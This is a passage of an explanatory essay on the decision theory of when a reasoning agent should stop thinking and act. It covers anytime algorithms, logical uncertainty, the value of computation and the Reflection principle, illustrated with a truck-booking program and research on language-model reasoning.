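# Should an AI act now when more thinking might reverse its decision?

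## What does it mean for more thinking to reverse a decision?

An agent that reasons step by step always has a best answer so far, but a few more steps may overturn it, so the agent needs a way to decide when to stop reasoning and act. Decision theorists have studied this problem since at least the 1960s. Engineers of robots and medical software faced it in the 1980s, and language models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer have made it a practical question again.

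A delivery firm uses a program to book trucks. The program has tomorrow's addresses, loads and driving times, and it receives no new information while it computes. Ten trucks are certain to be enough, and booking them would make the firm $600. Booking nine would make $1,000 if some set of routes lets them reach every address, and nothing otherwise. After ten seconds, the program roughly estimates a 50% chance that nine trucks are enough, so it prefers to book ten (option A). After a minute, it has found routes that let nine trucks reach all but one address. It raises its estimate to 80% and prefers nine (option B). After an hour, it might prove that nine trucks cannot reach every address, and it would then go back to ten.

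The percentages are credences, or degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a common way to connect credences to action through betting: someone with credence p in a sentence will pay up to p dollars for a bet that returns one dollar if the sentence is true. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent, and an option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If dollars stand in for utility, nine trucks are worth 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 after ten seconds and 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 after a minute, while ten trucks are worth 600 at both times. The agent's preference switches to nine trucks when its credence rises above 60%.

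A reversal is a change in which option an agent prefers, caused by further computation rather than new observation. If more thinking raised the agent's estimate about the routes from 65% to 95%, that would be a big change of opinion but not a reversal, because the agent already preferred nine trucks at 65%. A rise from 58% to 62% would be a reversal, because the preferred option changes between those two figures.

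The booking program is also an anytime reasoner, which means it can stop at any moment and give its best answer so far. The idea goes back to Dean and Boddy (1988). *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* describes a robot beside a conveyor belt that has to classify each object after it comes into view and before it reaches the end of the belt. The time available varies with the speed of the belt and the number of objects on it. Dean and Boddy wanted procedures that return some answer whenever they stop and better answers the longer they run, and they named these "anytime algorithms". They assumed that utility rises steadily with time spent deliberating.

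That assumption matters a great deal. If every extra second improved the answer, every reversal would be a correction, and the only reason to stop thinking would be the time it takes. But more thinking isn't guaranteed to improve the booking program's answer. Suppose nine trucks can do the job, but the routes are hard to find. An hour of failed search would reasonably lower the program's credence that nine are enough and send it back to ten, and it would have been better off acting after a minute.

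A language model's thinking is its test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses on one question, much of it as written reasoning. Researchers have applied the anytime idea directly to these models. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training a model with a randomly drawn thinking budget so that it learns to give its best solution from unfinished reasoning. Experimenters test what a model would answer partway through by cutting its reasoning trace (the text it writes on the way to an answer) and making it answer from what is left. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) does this at a series of fixed lengths.

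Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, made such cuts on mathematics and programming problems. They found that openly downloadable models behave almost like anytime reasoners, in that later cuts usually gave more accurate answers. Among the exceptions were programming tasks where a late cut did slightly better than no cut. After an early cut on hard problems, models often went on reasoning inside the answer itself, which could grow to ten times its normal length. Even when average accuracy rises with more thinking, some individual answers can get worse. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) documents that models sometimes reach a correct answer and then abandon it as they keep reasoning.

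### Doubts that thinking alone could settle

The program's uncertainty about the nine trucks is different from uncertainty about tomorrow's traffic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer whose algorithm an observer knows but whose output the observer has not seen. If the computer's input depends on an unseen coin toss, thinking can't reveal how the coin fell, and someone has to look. This is empirical uncertainty. If the computer instead calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, the observer could find the answer by computation alone, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not yet computed.

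Most real decisions involve both thinking and observation, and a single inquiry can pass from one to the other. The philosopher Julia Staffel, in *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, describes a detective, Fletcher, investigating a murder for which the real killer has framed a man called Fred. After a first look at the evidence, she is 90% confident that Fred did it. Going over the same evidence again, she notices details that don't fit, and her confidence drops to 2%. If she had been about to arrest Fred, more thinking would have reversed her decision. In another version, rethinking only lowers her confidence to 50%, and she has to return to the scene, where a further piece of evidence lowers it to 2%.

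Staffel calls an opinion like Fletcher's 90% a transitional attitude, one that a thinker holds partway through her reasoning and discards as she continues. A terminal attitude is the one the thinker holds when she has finished. Staffel observes that people are reluctant to act on transitional attitudes unless something forces them to, such as the time limit in a logic exam. In her example, a student named Una must say whether a formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true whatever the truth values of its parts. Una starts out 50% confident that it is. A truth table raises her confidence to 80%, and she begins a proof as a check, but time runs out and she writes "tautology". With a few more minutes, the proof would have made her virtually certain, and her answer would have been the same. An anytime reasoner is in Una's position until its computation ends, which may never happen.

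A finished proof could instead be described as giving Una new evidence, which would make thinking a kind of observation. Staffel acknowledges this rival way to describe such cases. The choice between acting and thinking doesn't seem to depend much on which description we use. Una differs from someone waiting to see a coin because she already has everything she needs to get the answer except time.

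### Savage's digit of pi

Standard decision theory does not allow Una's 80%. Leonard Savage, a statistician who helped build the theory, described the problem in a 1967 paper, which is the starting point for *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019). Savage wrote that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Suppose the prize for naming the digit is one dollar and the computer time to find it costs five. The sensible course is to guess, which wins ten cents on average, but the theory does not allow the 10% credence behind the guess. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking or whether that would entail paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". The philosopher Ian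 Hacking, responding to Savage, stressed that the difficulty is entirely general and not specific to pi.

The trouble comes from one rule of probability: if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Garrabrant and colleagues apply the rule to the claim, call it φ, that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, it is a truth of mathematics, and so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. Hence

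$$P(\varphi) \geq P(1+1=2) = 1.$$

If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation forces P(φ) down to 0. Either way 10% is out of bounds.

Seidenfeld and colleagues reach the same result through betting. In probability theory, an agent divides its credence among the possible states of the world, and the sixth decimal of pi is 2 in all of them. An agent with a 10% credence that the digit is 2 will sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if it is. The agent then loses ninety cents in every state. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and on the standard view an agent open to one has incoherent credences.

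The ideally rational agent of the theory knows every logical consequence of what it believes. If it is given the truck problem, its credence that nine trucks suffice is 0 or 1 from the start. A report of roadworks could still change its preference, but an hour of computing could not, because it has nothing left to compute. The theory therefore gives no guidance on when to stop thinking.

Real agents cannot always find the best action by trying harder. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, a 1987 conference paper put online much later, Horvitz (2013) notes that the classical idea of rationality tacitly assumes enough computing power to do so. Horvitz was working on medical decision systems, which store doctors' knowledge as a network of propositions with probabilistic links. Exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, which means that no known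 method is fast in the worst case, and medicine often needs difficult networks of this kind. Horvitz argued that, under time pressure, a rough method known to be suboptimal can still have higher expected value than the complete analysis.

Several repairs to the theory have been proposed, and each requires giving something up. One group of proposals loosens the rules so that an agent can treat logically equivalent sentences differently. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that people's actual ignorance of mathematics may not follow the loosened rules either, and that these proposals don't explain how the agent should decide.

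They also examine a cleverer device, in which a statistician knows pi only as far as 3.14159. An assistant draws 10<sup>16</sup> random points in a circle and reports how many land in a certain region, without mentioning that the region is the inscribed square, whose share of the circle is exactly 2/π. Ordinary statistical inference from these reports estimates the share so precisely that the assistant can put the statistician's probability that the next digit is 2 above 99.9%. The statistician learns from this computation just as they would from an observation, but only while the assistant doesn't reveal what the region is. Once the statistician takes into account that it is the square, the share is a mathematical constant again and coherent doubt about it is impossible.

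Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to measure how incoherent an agent is, instead of treating all incoherence as equally bad. For a single credence about a mathematical constant, one of their measures is the distance from the true value. They also show conditions under which an initially incoherent agent's incoherence shrinks to zero as it updates roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Una's 80% is therefore a reasonable credence to hold on the way to certainty, but this doesn't settle whether she should start the proof. Logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues' method for giving probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, doesn't settle it either. They say the method is not a decision-making algorithm.

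### Acting, thinking on, and committing in advance

An agent that is unsure of something it could compute has three choices. The booking program can act on its present answer and reserve nine trucks after a minute. It can think further and leave the booking open. Or it can commit to a policy, a rule that fixes what it will do in each situation and after each result of its reasoning. For example, its policy could be to search until four o'clock, then book nine trucks if it has found a full set of routes and ten if it hasn't.

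Unlike simply thinking longer, adopting a policy settles in advance what the later conclusion can change. The policy can even require the agent to disregard some conclusions. Suppose the truck owner offers a large discount to any firm that agrees to take ten trucks every day for a month, with no right to cancel. The program may do best to sign, knowing that on some mornings it will work out that nine would have been enough and will have to take ten anyway. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if it picks the policy that looks best from an earlier state of belief and keeps following it after learning more.

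If thinking used no resources and nothing else changed in the meantime, the program could search until it had the answer. The most obvious cost of thinking is the processor time, electricity and money it uses. Horvitz separates what a computation adds to the agent's knowledge of its problem from the cost of the computing itself. This distinction underlies the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the chosen act from further thinking, minus the cost of that thinking. Even one question can use a noticeable amount of resources. Wu and colleagues report that the model GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average for each problem in a programming benchmark, running on a data-centre processor.

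Thinking also takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. Dean and Boddy remark that for the robot at the conveyor belt, a right answer that comes too late is no better than no answer. Much language model training ignores this problem. As *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) explains, the environment usually stays still while the model reasons and changes only when the model acts. That works well enough for programming exercises, but in traffic or a market, the situation may change before the model finishes, so even sound reasoning may no longer apply.

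*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) counts other agents' actions, along with new hazards and opportunities, among the things that happen while an agent is still reasoning. If a rival firm happens to book the last trucks, that is one more change in the world. The problem is different when others act *because* the agent is thinking. A truck owner who learns that the program is still weighing nine against ten can make an offer that expires in thirty seconds, before the program has found its near-complete routes. A faster computer would cut the electricity bill and the delay, but it might not help much against an owner who can predict the program's conclusion and set the price to match.

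## How much is another step of thinking worth?

If nobody reacts to the booking program's thinking and nothing else changes while it computes, the program only has to compare how much another hour of search would improve its decision with the loss from spending that hour. Decision theorists first developed this comparison for observations and later applied it to computations.

### Good's theorem

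In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells his example of a bet on a horse called Eclipse. One estimate of Eclipse's chances uses only the fact that the champion jockey will ride, and another uses many further facts about the race. Ayer was criticising the view that probability is a logical relation between a claim and some evidence. On that view each estimate is correct relative to its own evidence, so there is no obvious reason to use the second when betting. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that, for an agent that maximises expected utility, making a free observation before choosing never has lower expected utility than choosing at once.

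For example, after ten seconds the truck firm's program has a 50% credence that nine trucks are enough, so it would book ten and the firm would make $600. Suppose another depot has already solved the same routing problem and will share the answer for free. Half the time the answer will be that nine are enough, and the firm will make $1,000. Otherwise it will book ten and make $600. The average is $800, so the answer is worth $200.

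For the general proof, let P(H<sub>i</sub>) be the agent's credence in hypothesis i, let u<sub>ij</sub> be the utility of act j if that hypothesis is true, and let E<sub>k</sub> be the possible results of the observation. An agent that chooses now can expect

$$\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij} \;=\; \max_j \sum_k \Big[\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}\Big].$$

The right-hand side only splits each act's expected utility into one part for each result. An agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result, so by Bayes' rule it can expect

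$$\sum_k P(E_k)\max_j \sum_i P(H_i \mid E_k)\,u_{ij} \;=\; \sum_k \max_j \Big[\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}\Big].$$

The two expressions differ only in the order of "max" and "sum". The bracketed numbers can be arranged in a table with a row for each act and a column for each result. The sum of the largest numbers in each column is at least as large as the sum of any row. It equals the largest row sum only if one act is best, or tied for best, whatever the result.

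Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* states the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the observation uses no resources. The theorem also assumes Savage's decision theory, in which the act and the state of the world together determine the outcome, and it fails in at least one rival theory. The observation must not change the state of the world or the available acts. Skyrms illustrates a violation with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. The agent must also be certain that it will update its credences by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. An agent that updates correctly but always picks the worst option has no reason to observe first.

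Before Good, Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and Savage proved one in 1954. Torsell points to another forerunner, a 1931 paper on repeated bets by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Torsell illustrates Hosiasson's argument with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads 80% of the time, blue coins 30%, and the average coin is fair, so two in five coins must be red. Someone who bets on each toss without seeing the colour will win half the time. Someone who sees the colour can bet on heads for red and tails for blue, and will win 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 74% of the time. Hosiasson's argument covers only repeated bets of this kind and makes some assumptions about frequencies that Good's proof doesn't need.

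### From observations to computations

Good's proof assumes Savage's ideal agent, which has nothing left to compute, so it doesn't apply directly to an hour of route-searching. Skyrms shows that the theorem holds whatever kind of event changes the agent's credence, even pure thought, as long as the agent regards the change as learning. This means, for example, that on the supposition that its later credence in a claim will be 80%, its credence now must be 80%. Its present credence is therefore the average of the credences it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities.

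In the truck example, the best available act is worth $600 if the program's credence is 60% or lower. Above 60%, it is worth $1,000 times the credence. Suppose the credence is 50%, and an hour of search will move it to 80% or 20% with equal chance. The best act will then be worth $800 or $600, which averages $700, so the search adds $100. A search that could only move the credence to 55% or 45% would add nothing, because the program would book ten trucks either way.

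The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this reasoning into a rule for choosing computations. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises the version in their book *Do the Right Thing*. Let α be the act the agent prefers now, α<sub>S</sub> the act it will prefer after a computation S, and C(S) the cost of the computation, which they take to depend only on its length. The value of the computation is

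$$V(S) = E[U(\alpha_S)] - E[U(\alpha)] - C(S).$$

If the hour of search costs $30, its value is $700 − $600 − $30 = $70. The ideal agent keeps performing whichever computation has the highest value until none has a positive value, and then acts.

Russell and Wefald tested the idea on the board game Othello. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013), an early follow-up that went online much later, reports a match between an improved version of their program and alpha-beta search, the standard method, looking six moves ahead. The improved program won six games to two and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for alpha-beta. Eight games are weak evidence of which program played better, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference in the number of positions examined.

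*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same comparison of benefits and drawbacks to AI agents that operate software through its on-screen controls. Such an agent has to decide whether to reason further, call a tool, gather evidence or check a result. Some of these steps are also actions. A tool call can press a button as well as return information, so the agent then has the same problem as Costello with the match.

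### Why the chance of a reversal is misleading

The probability that more thinking will change an agent's mind is a poor measure of what that thinking is worth. Suppose the agent is choosing between two bets. Option A pays 1 if some mathematical claim is true, and option B pays 1 if it is false. The table gives three computations the agent might perform, ignoring the time and computing power they use.

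| Credence now | Credence afterwards | Chance of reversal | Best option now | Best option afterwards, on average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.53 or 0.49, equally likely | 50% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 1 (90% likely) or 0 (10% likely) | 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 or 0.55, equally likely | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

In the first row, the agent prefers A now. If its credence rises to 0.53, it will keep A, worth 0.53, and if it falls to 0.49, it will switch to B, worth 0.51. The average is 0.52, a gain of only 0.01. In the second row, the agent will probably confirm what it already believes, but one time in ten it will discover that A is worth nothing and switch to B, which is certain to be worth 1.

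The gain is the chance of a reversal multiplied by how much better the new option looks than the old one. That is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 in the first row and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 in the second. If each computation lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05, the agent should perform only the second, even though the first is five times as likely to change its decision.

Thinking can be valuable even when the credence is near one half. If the agent at 0.51 could settle the claim completely, it would gain 0.49. The computation in the first row is nearly worthless because it barely moves the credence, so even if the agent switched options, the new one would be hardly better than the old.

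### Computations that cannot change the choice

The third row has the second-largest change of opinion, but the computation is worth nothing because the agent would choose A at both 0.95 and 0.55. After accounting for the resources it uses, the computation is a small loss.

Russell's Othello program uses this to decide which positions to ignore. It ignores a position deep in the search if no change in that position's estimated value could change which move looks best. The program can often determine this without evaluating the position, because the players' other options limit how much a change there can affect the estimated value of the first move.

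The first few minutes of thinking can therefore be worth nothing while later ones are worth a lot. The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that information needn't have diminishing returns. An agent whose credence is well inside the range where A is best gains nothing from information that shifts it only slightly. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer 2024) shows that this depends on how one measures the amount of information and on who chooses it. On a natural measure, if the agent can choose the most useful information of a given amount, even a small amount has positive value and returns never increase. If it instead gets the least useful information of that amount, a small amount is worthless from almost any starting credence.

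Suppose again that the agent's credence is 0.9. A computation that will move it to 0.95 or 0.85 is worthless, because neither result would change the agent's decision. A quick check with a 1-in-200 chance of refuting the claim has an expected gain of 0.005, even though it provides slightly less information, as measured by the expected fall in entropy (a standard measure of uncertainty). An agent with little time may therefore do better to look for an unlikely but decisive error than to refine its estimate.

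### Two computations that are useless alone

Always performing the computation with the highest value can fail if the agent values each computation as though it were the last. Suppose that on another morning nine trucks are enough only if five can cover the north of the city and four can cover the south. The program gives each a 50% chance, independently, so it puts the chance that nine are enough at 25% and would book ten. It can check either half of the city for $20.

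If it checks only the north and the routes work, its credence rises to 50%, which is still below the 60% it needs to book nine trucks. If they don't work, its credence falls to zero. It books ten trucks in both cases, so checking the north alone is worth −$20, and so is checking the south alone. A program that judges the checks separately will stop immediately. But there is a 25% chance that both halves work, and the firm then makes $400 more by booking nine, so the chance of finding this out is worth $100 on average. The program needs the second check only if the first succeeds, so the expected cost is $30, and planning to check both halves in this way is worth $70.

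*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), a paper on combining forecasts, gives an even starker example. Two experts each see a separate random bit, 0 or 1, and the goal is to predict whether the bits differ. Either bit alone leaves the chances at 50–50, but both together give the answer. The paper calls such signals informational complements. It is also possible to make the opposite mistake and overvalue a signal. If both experts see the same bit, each signal is valuable alone, but the second adds nothing to the first.

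Similar effects arise when an agent compares many options. Frazier and Powell, in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, find that with many identical alternatives and a limited number of measurements, it is often better to ignore some alternatives than to measure them all equally. A little information about each may not be enough to change the choice.

The full definition of the value of computation avoids the problem. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) presents it, an agent should value a computation assuming that it will continue optimally, and subtract a penalty for all the computation it expects to do. The value of checking the north then includes the benefit of making it worthwhile to check the south. Estimating this full value is much harder than looking one step ahead. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*,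 show that the one-step assumption is untenable in general, although their Othello program relied on it and still soundly beat alpha-beta search.

### Thinking as a decision process of its own

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats the choice of computations as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. Each state is the list of results computed so far. In each state, the agent can either run another computation, which subtracts a fixed amount c from its utility, or stop and take the act with the highest estimated utility. The value of a policy for thinking is then the expected utility of the act the agent finally takes, minus c times the expected number of computations, N.

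Their first result limits how long the best policy thinks on average. No amount of computing can gain more than learning the true utility of every act at once, which decision theorists call the value of perfect information. The best policy must also do at least as well as stopping immediately. So it can't expect to spend more on computing than perfect information is worth:

$$c\,E[N] \;\leq\; E\big[\max_i U_i\big] - \max_i \mu_i.$$

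Here U<sub>i</sub> is the true utility of act i and μ<sub>i</sub> is the agent's present estimate of it. When the booking program is at 50%, the right-hand side is $200, which is what the other depot's answer was worth. If a minute of search costs $2, then under the best policy the program searches for at most 100 minutes on average.

An optimal policy limits how much an agent computes on average, but may not limit how much it computes in a single run. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between a safe act worth 1/2 and a risky act that yields 1 with a probability of either 1/3 or 2/3, each equally likely at the start. The agent can simulate the risky act as often as it likes. A simulated success doubles the odds that the probability is 2/3, and a failure halves them. After one success and one failure, the odds are back where they began. If simulating was worthwhile at the start, it is worthwhile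 again now, however many simulations the agent has already run. This can happen any number of times, so an unlucky agent can follow the best policy and still give up more utility by simulating than the decision was worth. Hay and colleagues remark in their introduction that an optimal policy could compute forever, but by their theorem it stops with probability one.

The same example shows how looking only one step ahead goes wrong. After one success, the risky act is worth 5/9, so the agent prefers it to the safe act. One more success would strengthen that preference, and one failure would produce a tie, so a single further simulation has no value. Two further simulations could change the decision. There is a 2/9 chance that both end in failure, which would lower the risky act's value to 4/9 and make the safe act better by 1/18. Running both is therefore worth 2/9 × 1/18 = 1/81, or about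 0.012, and the agent should carry on if they take little enough time and compute.

Hay and colleagues prove that a one-step estimate can make an agent stop too early but never too late. If one more computation is worth doing, the best policy also continues, since it could always perform that computation and then stop. They also show that a one-step estimate favouring stopping is safe to trust when it would also favour stopping in every state the agent could reach by computing further.

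This second result sometimes gives a fixed limit on thinking. Suppose the risky act's chance of success is, at first, equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. As simulations accumulate, each new one changes the estimate less. Eventually no single simulation can improve the decision enough to justify running it, and this remains true from then on. Hay and colleagues show that the best policy runs at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the utility lost by running each one. If c is 0.001, the limit is 247.

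Hay and colleagues also show that an agent can't give each computation a fixed score and always pick the highest. In their example, one act is worth 1.5 or −1.5 with equal chance, and a second is worth 1.75 or 0.25 with equal chance. The second looks better at first because its average is 1, while the first's is 0. If these are the only options, learning the first act's value gains 0.25 on average. Learning the second's gains nothing, because the agent would choose the second act even if it were worth 0.25. Now add a third act known to be worth exactly 1. Learning the first act's value still gains 0.25, but learning the second's now gains 0.375, because the agent can take the third act if the second is worth only 0.25. When they solve the whole problem, subtracting 0.2 for each computation, adding the third act also changes the best first computation from learning the first act's value to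 learning the second's.

One approximate rule, tested in Go, stops simulating when an upper limit on the value of another simulation falls below a threshold, and saves the unused simulations for later moves. It won up to 64% of games against a widely used method with the same budget. Exact solutions are rarely practical because, as *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes, deciding optimally what to compute can be harder than solving the original problem.

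## Should an agent act on the conclusion it expects to reach later?

The estimate of what an hour of search was worth to the truck firm's program assumed that the program's present credence equals the average of the credences it might hold afterwards. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that rationality requires this in general, and he called the requirement Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

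$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r.$$

Cr<sub>0</sub> is the agent's credence now and Cr<sub>1</sub> its credence at some later time. The equation is Skyrms's condition for a change of credence to count as learning, and the averaging rule follows from it:

$$Cr_0(A) = \sum_r r \cdot Cr_0\big(Cr_1(A) = r\big).$$

Van Fraassen's original argument was about betting. Suppose the program has a 50% credence that nine trucks are enough, even though it is sure that its credence will be 80% in an hour. It will now accept 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if nine are enough, and in an hour it will pay 80 cents to buy the ticket back. It loses 30 cents whether or not nine are enough.

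If Reflection holds, an agent that foresees reversing its decision should reverse it now. The program prefers nine trucks when its credence is above 60%. If every credence it might reach in the next hour is above 60%, then so is their average, which under Reflection equals its current credence, and the program should already prefer nine.

Even a very probable reversal gives the agent no reason to switch now, because its present credence already accounts for that possibility. Suppose the program's credence is 58%. It thinks there is a 90% chance that an hour of search will raise this to 62%, and a 10% chance that the search will turn up a serious obstacle and lower it to 22%. The average is 58%, as Reflection requires. The program is therefore 90% confident that in an hour it will prefer nine trucks. But booking nine now is worth $580 on average and booking ten is worth $600, so if it has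 to decide now, it should book ten. If it can wait, the search will raise the expected profit to 0.9 × 620 + 0.1 × 600 = $618, minus the cost of searching. The agent should act on the average of its possible later credences, which can favour a different option from the conclusion it will most probably reach.

### When the later self is a poor guide

An agent that expects its judgment to get worse shouldn't follow Reflection. Van Fraassen (1995) compares the critics' examples to the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that the Sirens' song would impair him. Briggs collects several. In one, from David Christensen, you are certain that you will soon take a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. In another, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget what you had. Because you eat spaghetti one night in ten, your later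 credence that you had it tonight will be 10%. You shouldn't adopt the later credence now in either case.

In the first example, a bookmaker could still profit by buying a ticket from you today for a cent that pays out if you fly, then selling it back to you for 99 cents once you have taken the drug. Briggs argues that this sure loss reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence, because your present credences are consistent with one another and include the belief that your later ones will be wrong.

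Briggs replaces Reflection with a qualified version, which applies only if the agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule on true evidence. An agent that expects some error can correct for it:

$$Cr_0(A \mid Cr_1(A) = r) = r - D_r.$$

D<sub>r</sub> is the amount by which the agent expects a later credence of r to exceed what its evidence will support. Briggs applies this to an example from Patrick Maher. You are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed, and he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he doesn't know, he will guess, with a 50% chance of being right. If you suppose that he will convince you of heads, your credence in heads should be 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95. He would leave you with a credence of 1, so D<sub>r</sub> is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

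The case is different when an agent expects to change its mind for good reasons. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has made a great discovery but knows that most scientists in her position justifiably come to doubt theirs within three months. Briggs argues that she should lower her credence now, rather than wait for the contrary evidence, if she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading and expects to respond to it properly.

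### Estimates that change without new evidence

All these examples involve evidence, drugs or memory. Briggs derives the qualified principle from the laws of probability, which do not allow uncertainty about whether a set of routes exists. Spohn (2023) limits the principle to empirical matters because it holds that the formal sciences need different methods. Yet the program that sells its ticket for 50 cents and buys it back for 80 loses the same 30 cents whether an observation or a computation changed its credence.

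*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of Reflection for mathematics. It describes an algorithm that estimates a quantity from whatever arguments it has received so far. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120. Before any calculation, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The second is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty digits, the estimate is 78, which is exact. This is well below the first estimate, but nobody could have predicted that without doing some of the calculation.

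Their condition is that the algorithm shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y | Π) is its estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and Π′ is a smaller set drawn from Π, then

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

Christiano and colleagues point out that an algorithm could satisfy this equation by treating any question about its own later estimate as a special case and returning its present one, even if its estimates predictably drifted in one direction. They therefore also consider a test that an algorithm can't pass this way, which checks whether its errors average out to zero over a range of problems and are uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. But they prove that, for one type of problem, computing a linear estimate that passes such a test exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle.

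### A market in unproved claims

Logical induction, a method Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, gives probabilities to unproved claims. It satisfies a form of Reflection without a special rule for it. In this method, a reasoner's credences are prices in a market. A share in a claim pays one dollar if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner with a credence of 50% will buy or sell a share for 50 cents. A slow theorem-prover runs alongside the market and releases new proofs each day.

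The traders are computer programs that read past prices and place orders. They must be reasonably fast, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the number of days. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and a reasoner kept pricing claims of the form "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents. A very simple trader could profit by selling a share in each claim, since it would have to pay out on only about one in ten. If no fast program can predict the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents to stop this trader from getting richer forever. The price can settle long before the theorem-prover reaches those digits.

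Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces such prices. Each day, it simulates a growing collection of traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines their orders as if a single firm had placed them. It then searches for prices at which the firm could gain at most a tiny amount, whichever claims turn out to be true.

Traders can also profit from predictable changes in price. A trader that foresees a rise can buy today and sell later, like the bookmaker with the truck ticket. One theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call No Expected Net Update, rules out such patterns in the long run:

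$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) \approx_n \mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\big].$$

φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub> and so on are a list of claims that a fast program can write out. P<sub>n</sub> is the price on day n, E<sub>n</sub> is the reasoner's expectation on day n, and f(n) is a later day. The symbol ≈<sub>n</sub> means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. The formula means that the reasoner learns to set today's price equal to the price it expects on day f(n).

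A second theorem, Self-Trust, covers what the reasoner believes on the supposition that it will later be confident:

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\, I_n\big] \gtrsim_n p_n\, \mathbb{E}_n\big[I_n\big].$$

The term **1**(φ<sub>n</sub>) is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. I<sub>n</sub> is 1 if the price on day f(n) will be clearly above p<sub>n</sub>, 0 if it won't be above p<sub>n</sub>, and between 0 and 1 if it will be only slightly above. Roughly, the probability the reasoner gives a claim, on the condition that it will later give that claim a probability above 95%, is at least 95%, even if it considers the claim improbable today.

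The in-between values of I<sub>n</sub> deal with a paradox about a sentence that states that its own price on a certain day will be below 50 cents. If the price that day is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false. A reasoner that supposes it will set exactly that price should therefore give the sentence a probability near zero, but plain Reflection would require 50%. A logical inductor gives a probability near zero in this case, and about 50% if it supposes only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents.

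These theorems don't help the booking program much on any particular morning. They describe what happens in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how quickly the prices improve are poor. They also prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so its first million days of prices could be nonsense and it would still satisfy every theorem. An agent that has to act after an hour can't tell from the theorems whether to trust its credence at that point.

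### How far a credence is likely to move

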